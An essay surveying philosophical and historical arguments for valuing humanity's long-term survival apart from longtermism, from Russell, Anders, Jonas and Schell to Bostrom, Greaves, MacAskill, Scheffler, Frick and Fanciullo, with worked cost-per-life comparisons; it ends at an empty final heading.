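# Caring about humanity's long-term survival without longtermism

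## What does longtermism claim, and what would it mean to separate survival from it?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority for people alive today. Philosophers at Oxford did much to develop it, and many of its supporters belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermists are concerned with effects thousands or even millions of years away. Political calls to think ahead about climate change or poverty tend to cover a few decades, perhaps a century, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of the view.

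Longtermists have also developed much of the modern case for preventing human extinction, meaning the end of the human species with no successors. But plenty of people who have never heard of longtermism don't want humanity to die out, and some people were working to prevent nuclear extinction decades before the word "longtermism" existed.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then the usual phrase was "people interested in x-risk reduction", where x-risk is short for existential risk. MacAskill disliked that phrase partly because it blurred the difference between working to prevent extinction and caring about the distant future. Someone who cares little about the distant future might still work hard to prevent extinction, because the risk this century looks high and a lot can be done about it. People who care a great deal about the distant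 future might instead work on political institutions or on people's values.

MacAskill first defined longtermism as the view that effects on the very long run matter most. That view is now called strong longtermism, which holds that positively influencing the long-term future is *the* key moral priority. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he felt "very confident in the weak form" but was less happy to defend the strong one in public. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) does defend the strong form, applying it to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or what career a person picks. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take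 the far future to begin about 100 years after the decision, and they judge options by their expected benefits, given what people know when they choose. They also defend a parallel claim about what people ought to do.

### From future people to survival

In the same interview MacAskill gave the core argument in three steps: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we can make a difference to the world they live in.

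For the first step, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, offer a choice between sparing one person from torture ten years from now and sparing two people a hundred years from now. Nearly everyone would spare the two. If that is right, then pain does not matter less because it comes later, and the same goes for joy. (Economists discount future money, but largely because they expect future people to be richer. That is no reason to discount suffering.)

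How many future people there could be depends on how long humanity lasts and where it lives. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years. If humanity lasted that long, with ten billion people per century, there would be 10<sup>14</sup> (100 trillion) future lives. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a deliberately low figure. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup>, because they think it would be overconfident to rule out space settlement or conscious digital minds.

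Most people balk at the third step. They object that nobody can predict how our actions will affect the world in a thousand years, so those effects shouldn't make a difference to any calculation. Greaves and colleagues grant this for most actions, but they compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green, which rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. Some states of the world also persist once reached. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. So anyone who can lower the chance of extinction this century can predictably change the world a million years from now, without knowing anything else about it.

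Focusing only on survival may leave other gaps. An advanced AI system with the wrong goals, or a dictator who hands power to one, might keep control for as long as civilisation lasts. Preventing that would be a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is rather than in whether there is one.

The torture example concerns people who will exist whatever we do. To conclude from it that extinction is bad, one also has to claim that it is a loss if people who could have lived good lives never exist.

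Nick Bostrom, then also at Oxford, had accepted it and drawn the conclusion about survival long before the word longtermism existed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with the lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them. A utilitarian, who wants the most well-being in the world, would therefore seem bound to advance technology as fast as possible.

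Bostrom then argues that extinction would be far worse than delay, because it would lose the whole future rather than a tiny part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million. Utilitarians can therefore shorten "maximise expected utility" to "minimise existential risk". Bostrom thinks many non-utilitarians are committed to something similar, so long as they add up value across people and do not discount it much over time.

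### A worked example

Superclusters invite the suspicion that the argument only works with absurd numbers. Greaves and colleagues run it on a smaller future. They leave out space settlement, put ten billion people in each century, and give humanity just a 0.1% chance of surviving the billion years, or ten million centuries, for which the Earth should stay habitable. The expected number of future people is then:

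0.001 × 10<sup>7</sup> centuries × 10<sup>10</sup> people per century = 10<sup>14</sup> people

They then take a published estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying 10<sup>14</sup> people by that reduction of one in two million gives 50 million expected lives, at $400 each.

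Insecticide-treated bednets offer a benefit that is close to certain. They prevent malaria, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that they save a life for about $4,000. Spending $20 billion on bednets would save five million people if that rate held at such a scale. The deflection system has only a one in two million chance of affecting whether humanity survives, but its expected value is still ten times as high.

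The argument depends almost entirely on the size of the future. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% per century forever, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries, with 100 billion people in them. A 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years makes sense only if risk is likely enough to fall to almost nothing at some point. According to what philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Counting only the eight billion people already alive would also make the number of people at stake much smaller.

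| Whose lives count | Expected lives saved for $20 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion expected future people | 50 million | $400 |
| 100 billion expected future people (risk stays at 10% a century) | 50,000 | $400,000 |
| 8 billion people alive now | 4,000 | $5 million |
| Bednets, for comparison | 5 million | $4,000 |

In their paper, Greaves and MacAskill assume that even a ten-kilometre asteroid would have only a 1% chance of ending the species, and that astronomers have already found most of the large ones. If there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future people, further asteroid detection then saves 0.00003 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. Spending on pandemics saves 0.02, slightly fewer than bednets. Of the programmes they evaluate for future funding, only work on AI safety beats bednets at that population size. They put it at 100 lives per $100, but concede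 that no hard quantitative evidence exists in this area. The figure rests on their judgement that $1 billion would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. With 10<sup>24</sup> future people, all of these programmes easily beat bednets. So the argument still works with the smaller population, but it then depends on a guess about AI.

### Which catastrophes, and bad for whom?

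In this literature, "existential risk" is a broader term than "extinction risk". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses "existential catastrophe" to mean one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction, but also an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form that it cannot escape.

A global catastrophe is defined by how many people die. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at five billion deaths. A war that killed six billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt, even after several thousand years. A bloodless tyranny that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. The probabilities of the two can also differ widely. Ord puts the chance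 of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he saw a bigger difference between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and all of later history depends on them.

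Whether one agrees depends largely on a dispute in population ethics. On an impersonal view, the existence of more good lives makes the world better, even if their absence would have harmed no one. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse only for particular people, which in these debates usually means those already alive. Greaves and colleagues sum up the person-affecting attitude as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". This attitude excludes much of the future, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which people are born. A century later, the policy has made hardly anyone alive better off than they would otherwise have been, because without it different people would have been born.

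Bostrom saw that this would change the conclusion, and gave the last part of *Astronomical Waste* to it. If only existing people matter, sudden extinction takes perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion then alive. That is a vast loss, but of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease, and so preventing it becomes a very important aim that no longer dominates every other. There is a complication. Some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy a far better future, if medicine learned to halt ageing in time, and this would give them a reason to want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely. (Bostrom came back to this trade-off, for AI, in 2026.)

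A person can also be a longtermist without giving much weight to humanity's survival. Greaves and colleagues accept that on a person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad", but argue that people who hold this view should still be strong longtermists, because they can try to improve the lives that people and other beings will lead, for instance by ensuring that AI systems have the right values. A longtermist who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness might even prefer extinction. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, accordingly treats the goodness of continued survival as needing its own argument, and Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, list it among the assumptions of the standard case for reducing existential risk.

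### Three separate questions

*Are there other reasons to value survival?* This question is about justification. The most obvious candidate is that extinction would kill everyone alive. Another is that humanity, or something it has made, has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not for what it produces. A person could hold either view without relying on large estimates of the number of future people, such as 10<sup>14</sup>.

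Those reasons might yield many of the same priorities. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with the monetary value of its benefits, including lower risks of death. They value those lower risks using the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people are willing to pay for small cuts in risk, scaled up to one expected death prevented. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, equivalent to 10,000 people each paying $1,180 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Shulman and Thornley argue that this ordinary method justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes than governments do now.

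But it does not justify everything a longtermist would buy. Suppose a minister wants to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone alive, but gives no weight to people who might be born later. An engineer offers to build a sealed refuge for 1,000 people for $1 billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills everyone outside, after which the people inside would restart civilisation. (The numbers are invented.) The refuge would save one living person in expectation, while bednets for the same money would save 250,000. A longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people would value the same refuge at 100 billion lives. The minister wants humanity to survive but, given the minister's own values, is right to reject the refuge.

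Shulman and Thornley call such things "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive now. Someone who thought humanity's survival had great final value might well pay for the refuge without being a longtermist. So what to prioritize may depend on why one cares about survival.

Whether the institutions and language of risk work can be independent of longtermism is a historical question, which arguments about ethics will not settle. Bostrom defined "existential risk" in 2002 to cover both the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and the U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition leaves out the loss of potential, and an official can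 apply it without any opinion about people who will live in a million years. The Department of Homeland Security has since published a first assessment under the Act, which Pielke describes in *Global Existential Risks*.

However, a legal definition is weak evidence of independence, because it reveals little about who pressed for the law, who trains and pays the experts officials consult, or which risks those experts studied first. We also can't tell what an institution depends on today from its origin alone, since longtermists may have founded it for their own reasons and its staff and funders may since have found different ones.

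## Did anyone try to prevent human extinction before longtermism?

People can't try to prevent extinction until they believe it is possible and preventable. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan traces the idea of human extinction to the Enlightenment. Europeans had long told stories about the end of the world, but in those stories God judged everyone afterwards. Moynihan argues that by about 1800 some writers could imagine the universe continuing with nobody in it. Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), puts the main change in the 1850s, when physicists worked out that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable and Christianity was losing influence among educated people.

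On either dating, there was not much for anyone to do about it before 1945. Nobody can campaign against the death of the Sun.

### The first campaigns

On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords to look at the bomb "from the point of view of the future of mankind". He described walking past St Paul's and the British Museum and picturing them in rubble, surrounded by corpses, in the same speech, which Jonathan Schell quotes in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Hydrogen bombs made the danger far greater. Russell returned to it in a BBC broadcast, "Man's Peril", in December 1954, and wanted scientists to issue an authoritative statement on the effects of nuclear war, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*.

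That statement became *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). Its eleven signatories, most of them physicists, wrote as members of a species with a remarkable history, "whose disappearance none of us can desire". They thought the word "mankind" was too vague to frighten people, so they told readers that the danger was to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. They looked further ahead only near the end, where they wrote of continual progress in happiness, knowledge and wisdom. They didn't estimate how many people might live later, and someone who cared only about people already alive could have agreed with nearly all of the manifesto.

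One passage in the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto comes closer to longtermism. It calls the obliteration of London, New York and Moscow one of the "minor disasters" of a hydrogen-bomb war, because the world might recover from it in a few centuries. Almost thirty years later, Parfit made a similar distinction between a disaster humanity could recover from and extinction.

Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* recounts that the manifesto led directly to a conference of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The manifesto then led to a permanent organisation, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

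Women Strike for Peace drew on more immediate fears. The organisers estimated that 50,000 American women in 60 cities left their homes and jobs on 1 November 1961 to protest against nuclear weapons. One of their slogans was "End the Arms Race, Not the Human Race", but much of their campaign was about contaminated milk. Fallout from weapons tests contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that passes through cows into milk and builds up in children's bones. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave the group part of the credit. This agreement, the group's best-known success, addressed a worry about the health of living children but did little to reduce the number of weapons that might cause human extinction.

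### Anders: the dead and the unborn

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought hardly anyone had grasped what the hydrogen bomb had changed. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he divided history into three chapters: all men are mortal, all men are exterminable (after the death camps), and now mankind as a whole is exterminable. People had always died in a human world that outlived them, and could hope that somebody would remember them. If everybody dies, Anders argued, the past is lost too, because a love or struggle that nobody remembers is no different from one that never took place.

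Anders therefore thought extinction would destroy the dead and the unborn along with the living. Mankind, he wrote in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), is "spread over the provinces of time", and he told readers to widen their sense of time until remote futures felt like neighbouring communities. But he didn't think the reasons grew with the numbers. Deaths "cannot really be added", he held, since each one is unique. (He said this about mass murder, not about people who are never born, but it is hard to combine with multiplying anything by 10<sup>14</sup>.)

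Anders also did not expect the danger to pass. Even if states destroyed every bomb, they would still know how to build more, so people would have to keep choosing not to use them for as long as humanity existed. This is hard to reconcile with the time of perils hypothesis, which the longtermist calculation relies on. Anders's argument works just as well if humanity has only a few more centuries.

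### Jonas: a duty that ignores happiness

Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, began with technology in general. Grelz examined whether Anders influenced Jonas and found that ideas of global responsibility followed at least two distinct paths from the start.

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), Jonas argued that older moral rules, from "love thy neighbour" to Kant's, concerned people alive at the same time, because humans had little power to affect the more distant future. Technology had changed that, so he proposed a new rule, meant more for governments than for individuals: act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He developed the argument in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979).

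Jonas cared a great deal about future people. He complained that the unborn have no lobby, and that the culprits will be gone by the time they can object. But his rule does not depend on how good their lives would be. He held that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, a view sharply opposed to utilitarianism. In the book he added that the duty is, strictly speaking, to the idea of humanity rather than to future individuals, and that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, whereas someone who maximises expected value would do so if the odds and the prize were good enough.

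The word "genuine" matters too, because Jonas, like Ord, would not have been satisfied with survival in a permanent dystopia. He worried about drugs that control behaviour, genetic redesign, and even a cure for ageing. He argued that a society that abolished death would also have to abolish birth, and would then lose people who see the world for the first time.

Jonas had more trouble saying why anyone should accept the rule. He conceded that choosing the present good at the expense of the future involves no contradiction, and thought the duty's ultimate grounding could "only be metaphysical". In the 1972 lecture he admitted that he got stuck here. In the later book, as Theis (2019) explains in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, he tried to supply that grounding through ontology, the study of being, by asking why humans should exist at all. Readers who find 100 trillion expected lives a strange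 reason for a policy may well find his reason stranger. Jonas did argue for survival without appealing to any sum of well-being, but his foundation is at least as controversial.

### Schell: wanting people to be born

*The Fate of the Earth* reached a much wider public. Most people remember it as an inspiration for activists in the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to an article from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) on what people worried about climate change and extinction can learn from the nuclear age. In the book, the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a full-scale nuclear war could end the species, more by making the biosphere unfit for people than through the explosions. He admitted that this might be unlikely. But he wrote that extinction would end every human purpose for good, so the stake is in effect infinite, and "a fraction of infinity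 is still infinity". He concluded that people should act as though they knew that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

This resembles a longtermist calculation, but it can't rank extinction risks. If every chance of extinction counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-ten risk is no worse than a one-in-a-billion risk, and a government with a limited budget has no way to choose between them. Greaves and MacAskill can compare asteroids with pandemics because they use huge but finite numbers.

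Schell compared two imagined catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who eventually repopulate the Earth. In the second, some substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody's life is shortened but the species dies out. He used the comparison to separate two losses that nuclear extinction would combine, the deaths of everyone alive and the "second death", the cancellation of all future generations. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already written in the nineteenth century that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view, although Schell believed that nobody had asked about the second loss before the nuclear age.

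The difficulty is to say who suffers the loss. The living will be dead, and the unborn will never exist to mind. Schell faced this squarely, and agreed that nobody would miss human life if it ended. His first answer was that the *threat* of extinction already damages the living. He borrowed from Hannah Arendt the idea of a "common world" of institutions, art and knowledge, which people inherit and pass on. Marriage, politics and painting all assume that someone will come afterwards, and lose much of their point if no one will. (Samuel Scheffler later built a full philosophical argument on a similar thought.)

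Schell's argument up to this point rests entirely on people alive today, but he also thought people should want others to be born for their own sakes, much as parents want a child before they know anything about it. He thought it would be wrong to want future people merely as an audience for our works or as successors to finish our projects. No human being, he wrote, "living or unborn, should be regarded as an auxiliary". This goes well beyond a person-affecting view.

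Schell wasn't arguing for having as many people as possible. He thought that usefulness, justice and goodness are standards for judging things within human life, and can't measure the worth of human life as a whole. He also didn't think survival justified everything. Governments already excused abuses in the name of national security, and he feared what they might do if they claimed to be defending the species. He warned just as firmly against treating the present generation as bricks and mortar for a glorious future.

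### Nuclear winter and asteroids

The astronomer Carl Sagan soon put a number on the unborn, which Schell had refused to do. In December 1983 Sagan and four colleagues published calculations in *Science* suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill much of the planet for months. Many of the reasons these findings gave for avoiding war concerned living people. Famine could reach countries that no bomb had hit, and a state that struck first might ruin itself even if nobody fired back.

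But in an article for *Foreign Affairs* that winter, twenty years before *Astronomical Waste*, Sagan also considered future generations. He assumed a stable population, lifetimes of about a century and ten million more years for the species, which gives about 500 trillion people yet to come. He wrote that, by that measure, extinction would be a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. He mentioned other measures of the loss too, including culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives.

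In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, argued in the same journal that the cooling would be milder and that extinction was extremely unlikely. Most of the case against nuclear war still held, because such a war would still kill enormous numbers of people. But Sagan's factor of a million now applied only to whatever small chance of extinction remained.

Asteroid detection offers a different kind of evidence, since governments have had to justify paying for it. Interest grew after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. At the request of Congress, NASA produced *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), a plan for finding large asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth. It focused mainly on impacts that would ruin harvests worldwide and kill more than a quarter of the world's population. Two years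 later the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in *Nature* that an American's lifetime chance of dying in an impact was about 1 in 20,000, roughly the same as for a plane crash. Such impacts are very rare, but one would kill so many people that the average risk is not negligible, even without counting future generations.

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and by 2011 it had done so. In 2003 a NASA team recommended that the agency base its search goals on cost-benefit analysis. Two years later, Congress called these objects a threat to humankind and cited the extinction of the dinosaurs, but it directed NASA to look for smaller ones too, down to 140 metres across. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but couldn't end the species, so the smaller target makes more sense as a way to protect people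 alive now than as a way to protect humanity over the next million years.

### Were they longtermists already?

Longtermists count some of these people as forerunners. Ord credits Schell with the first deep exploration of why extinction would be bad, and Schell wrote of billions of years of civilisation ahead and called extinction now "a death in the cradle". Schell and Jonas probably held the weak form of longtermism, without the name. But neither accepted that the reason to save humanity grows in proportion to the number of future people, which is the claim longtermists need to rank asteroid deflection above bednets. Sagan came much closer to accepting it.

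Moynihan and Torres read this history differently. Moynihan presents the discovery that humanity could go extinct as part of its growing responsibility for its own future, and today's work on existential risk as a recent part of that process. Torres, a former longtermist who is now a prominent critic, treats longtermism as one of several positions on whether extinction would be bad. Another is that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. Moynihan's account fits Schell and Sagan fairly well, but Torres's fits the practical efforts better, because the women who marched over contaminated milk and the officials who paid for telescopes did not have to agree about future generations.

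Schell noticed a limit to these efforts in 1982. People had organisations to preserve almost everything they wanted, he wrote, but "no organization for the preservation of mankind". That was a little unfair to Pugwash, which had been bringing scientists together for 25 years. But Pugwash worked on weapons and war, and NASA would later look for asteroids. Neither was responsible for comparing all the ways humanity might end, or for looking for new ones. In 2005, Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford that took on that work.

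## What reasons to want humanity to last do not depend on counting future lives?

Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford mostly explained why extinction would be bad by pointing to the good lives it would prevent. Anders, Jonas and Schell had offered other explanations, and since about 2012 several philosophers have tried to develop similar ones in more detail. Mogensen describes a difficulty with all these explanations. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them early and horribly. The main difference is that other people will outlive them, and it is hard to explain why that should matter so much unless those other people's lives add to some total.

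Before comparing any of these reasons with longtermism, we need to know why extinction would be bad, as well as how long humanity would have to last, whether a small group of survivors would be enough, and how much people should give up to ensure humanity's survival.

### Scheffler's doomsday

In *The Afterlife*, a set of lectures at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to imagine living out their natural lives knowing that a giant asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. In a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, much as in the case Schell had imagined thirty years earlier. Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death, and he addresses people who don't expect to live on after death themselves.

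Scheffler thinks most of us would react with dismay to the prospect of human extinction, and not only on behalf of people we love. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, quotes his "afterlife conjecture", which is that people "would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities", see no reason to continue many of them, and become detached from them. The main example is cancer research, where a cure would help huge numbers of people, but probably not until today's researchers are dead. Without future patients, a researcher has little reason to go into the lab. Altshuler applies the same reasoning to earthquake prediction, campaigns against racial discrimination, rabbinical study and Cajun cooking. Someone might start brewing beer just for fun, but few people grow passionate about brewing without hoping that others will continue it.

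In their replies to Scheffler, Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf argued that more activities would keep their value than he thought. Friendship and making art seem worthwhile in themselves, and personal relationships might become more important to people who knew the end was coming. Scheffler accepts that plenty of activities would keep their value, so the disagreement is about how many would and how much value they would keep. Nobody has tested this, and a novel is weak evidence about what people would do. People could also change their projects. A cancer researcher might switch to relieving pain, and there may be enough work of that kind to fill a good life, even if it would still make sense to be sad about what was lost.

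Most people who don't believe in personal immortality get on with their lives perfectly well, whereas in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the book version of the lectures, Scheffler expects the approaching end of humanity to produce "apathy, anomie, and despair". From this he also draws the more surprising conclusion that the survival of strangers matters more to us, in this respect, than our own survival. This inference looks shaky, because everybody learns as a child that they will die, and people plan careers and write wills with this in mind. Nobody has had to plan around the end of humanity, so a more extreme reaction to it may only mean that people aren't used to the idea.

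The infertility case matters because nobody in it dies early. If Scheffler is even partly right, extinction would still make life worse for people alive now. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore want humanity to outlast everyone now alive. Scheffler claims that the harm would be more than psychological, because the activities themselves would lose value, as the cancer research would, whether or not anybody knew extinction was coming. If the harm were only psychological, an extinction that nobody foresaw would not cause it.

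### How long would be long enough?

Humanity will die out someday, and nearly everyone lives with that. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. His mother asks, "What is that your business?" The joke works because something billions of years away seems irrelevant to homework. But it is hard to explain why the end of humanity should spoil people's projects if it comes soon but not if it comes much later.

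Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review, worried that this makes human life a kind of Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when nobody new joins. Suppose that each generation's projects are worthwhile only if the next generation's are. The last generation has no successors, so its projects are worthless, which makes the previous generation's projects worthless too, and so on back to the present. Simone de Beauvoir's early work faces a similar problem. She argued, as Altshuler explains, that a finished project is pointless unless other people can take it up and build on it, and those people will need others in turn.

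The chain removes much less value if only part of the value of what people do depends on their successors. Suppose, for illustration, that half of it does and the other half comes from things like friendship. The last generation then loses half the value of its activities, the one before it loses a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. People living ten generations before the end lose about 0.05%. If nine-tenths of the value depends on successors, people need 43 generations after them, or somewhat over a thousand years, before their loss falls below 1%.

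On this reading, living people have a reason to want humanity to last for some centuries, perhaps a few thousand years. They have almost no reason to care whether it lasts for one million years or ten million, although that difference matters enormously in a longtermist calculation. The survival of a few scattered people wouldn't be enough, unless they could rebuild the laboratories and traditions that gave people's work its point. Because humanity's survival matters here for the sake of living people's activities, it would make no sense for them to give up more of those activities than survival would protect.

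### Love, valuation and reciprocity

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler called the reasons that come from our own projects "reasons of interest", and added three more kinds. Many people love humanity, so they have reasons of love to want it not to come to harm, as they would with a person they love. They have reasons of valuation because other things they value, such as singing, jokes and acts of kindness, would disappear along with humanity, and valuing something usually involves wanting it to continue. They also have reasons of reciprocity, because future people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for the value of much of what we do, so we owe them something in return.

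Hilary Greaves doubts that these reasons are a real alternative to the utilitarian case. Scheffler points out that people do love humanity, but someone who asked why they should worry about future generations can now ask why they should love humanity, which is much the same question. Greaves also thinks that reasons of interest face a dilemma. If they are reasons of self-interest, they are independent of the utilitarian case, but it seems grotesque to care about quadrillions of future people because their existence makes one feel better about cycling to work. Scheffler rejects that reading and says that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the interest then adds nothing to whatever made them matter. She concludes that future people matter for broadly utilitarian reasons, and that love and concern are how decent people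 respond to this.

The dilemma is a good objection to treating reasons of interest as a separate foundation, but Greaves's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Someone who loves jazz doesn't have to think its value is really the total well-being of its listeners. A utilitarian thinks a future with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good. Someone who loves humanity doesn't have to think so, and the two will disagree about what to do when the decision depends on how many people will exist.

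Love and valuation have no built-in time limit. Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, as long as people can flourish. A small community that kept its songs and jokes might be enough to satisfy this wish, at least for a while. People who love their families will give up a great deal for them but also have other commitments, and the same seems true of people who love humanity.

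### Frick: humanity as something to cherish

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts his own view with what he calls the Argument from Additional Lives, the impersonal case for survival in which more time means more happy lives and so a better world. ("Happy" here just means worth living.)

Many people deny that extra happy lives make the world better. The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. It implies that a couple who decide not to have a happy child haven't made the world any worse. Broome argues that such neutrality would have to be "greedy", meaning that it would cancel out real harms. Suppose that Ann exists alone with a well-being of 5. Adding Bob, with a well-being of 1, is supposed to be neutral. If Ann then loses one unit and Bob gains three, both have 4. That is better than 5 and 1, so it should also be no worse than Ann alone with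 5. But compared with Ann alone, Ann has lost one unit and the only other change is that Bob exists, which was meant to be neutral, so the outcome ought to be worse.

Frick replies that well-being has value only if somebody exists to have it. If there is going to be a child, it is better for that child to be happy, but this is no reason to create one. (He thinks we do have a reason not to create miserable people.) It follows that many populations of different sizes can't be ranked against each other, and in *On the survival of humanity* he rejects Broome's demand that a neutral addition must never cancel a harm. This is a real drawback, because Frick has to accept that the world isn't worse overall when Ann loses out in this way.

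Frick argues that we have a reason to keep humanity going even if additional lives don't provide one, because humanity has final value, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Its special features include language, reason, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. The right response to this kind of value is to cherish and protect what has it, which doesn't require making more of it. Frick therefore has a reason to want humanity to last longer, but not to want more people alive at a given time. Someone who only counts happy lives can't draw this distinction. They would think it no worse for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over millions of years.

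Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'* (2024), accepts that one can value the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more Sphinxes. But humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which disappears unless someone plants new trees. Frick can surely say that we should create people for the sake of humanity, as foresters plant trees for the sake of the forest. It is harder to say what counts as humanity surviving, just as it is hard to say how many trees make a forest. In one of Finneron-Burns's cases, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. The species still exists, but this would hardly comfort anyone who worries about extinction. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason.

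Frick imagines a case in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next one is born. He thinks much of what is valuable about humanity would be missing. So his reasons seem to favor preserving a living culture more than a gene pool. A small population would be enough if it could keep that culture going. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity consists of certain abilities, it could continue in beings that aren't human.

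### How much is humanity's special value worth?

Frick does not say how weighty his reasons are, or exactly what they are reasons to do. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that there is no principled way to settle these questions. He directs this criticism at everyone who adds a special value of humanity to the welfare of future people, including Scheffler and Frick.

Fanciullo compares extinction with several possible futures. If every future life would be miserable, extinction would be better, and people who think humanity has a special value seem to agree. He assumes they would say the same if every life were just barely not worth living. If every life were just barely worth living, it would be better for humanity to continue. If we then make the lives in that last future slightly bad, one at a time, at some point the future stops being better than extinction.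 If only welfare counts, that happens when the good and bad lives balance. If humanity has a special value too, it should happen later, which raises the question of how much later.

Suppose there are 1,000 future lives, each worth either plus one or minus one. If 500 are good and 500 are bad, the total is zero, and changing one good life to a bad one brings it to minus two. If humanity's special value is worth less than two, that one change outweighs it, and Fanciullo objects that a value so small is hardly worth positing. If it is worth 200, humanity's survival is better than extinction until 600 of the lives are bad, but nobody can explain why the value should be 200 rather than 100 or 400.

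Defenders could reply that some futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, and not precisely equal to it either. People say something similar about whether Bach or Einstein was the greater genius. Fanciullo answers that there must still be a first future that is definitely worse than extinction, and that any choice of where to put it looks arbitrary. He admits that this doesn't prove humanity has no special value, since there might be facts about its weight that we can't find.

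This isn't a very strong argument against believing in such a value, because almost any two different values raise the same puzzle. Nobody can say exactly how many headaches would outweigh the loss of the Sphinx, yet few people conclude that only welfare matters. The argument is more damaging when somebody has to set a budget. A minister who accepts everything Frick says still doesn't know whether to spend a billion dollars a year on humanity's survival or a trillion, while a longtermist can produce at least a rough figure.

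### Debts to the dead

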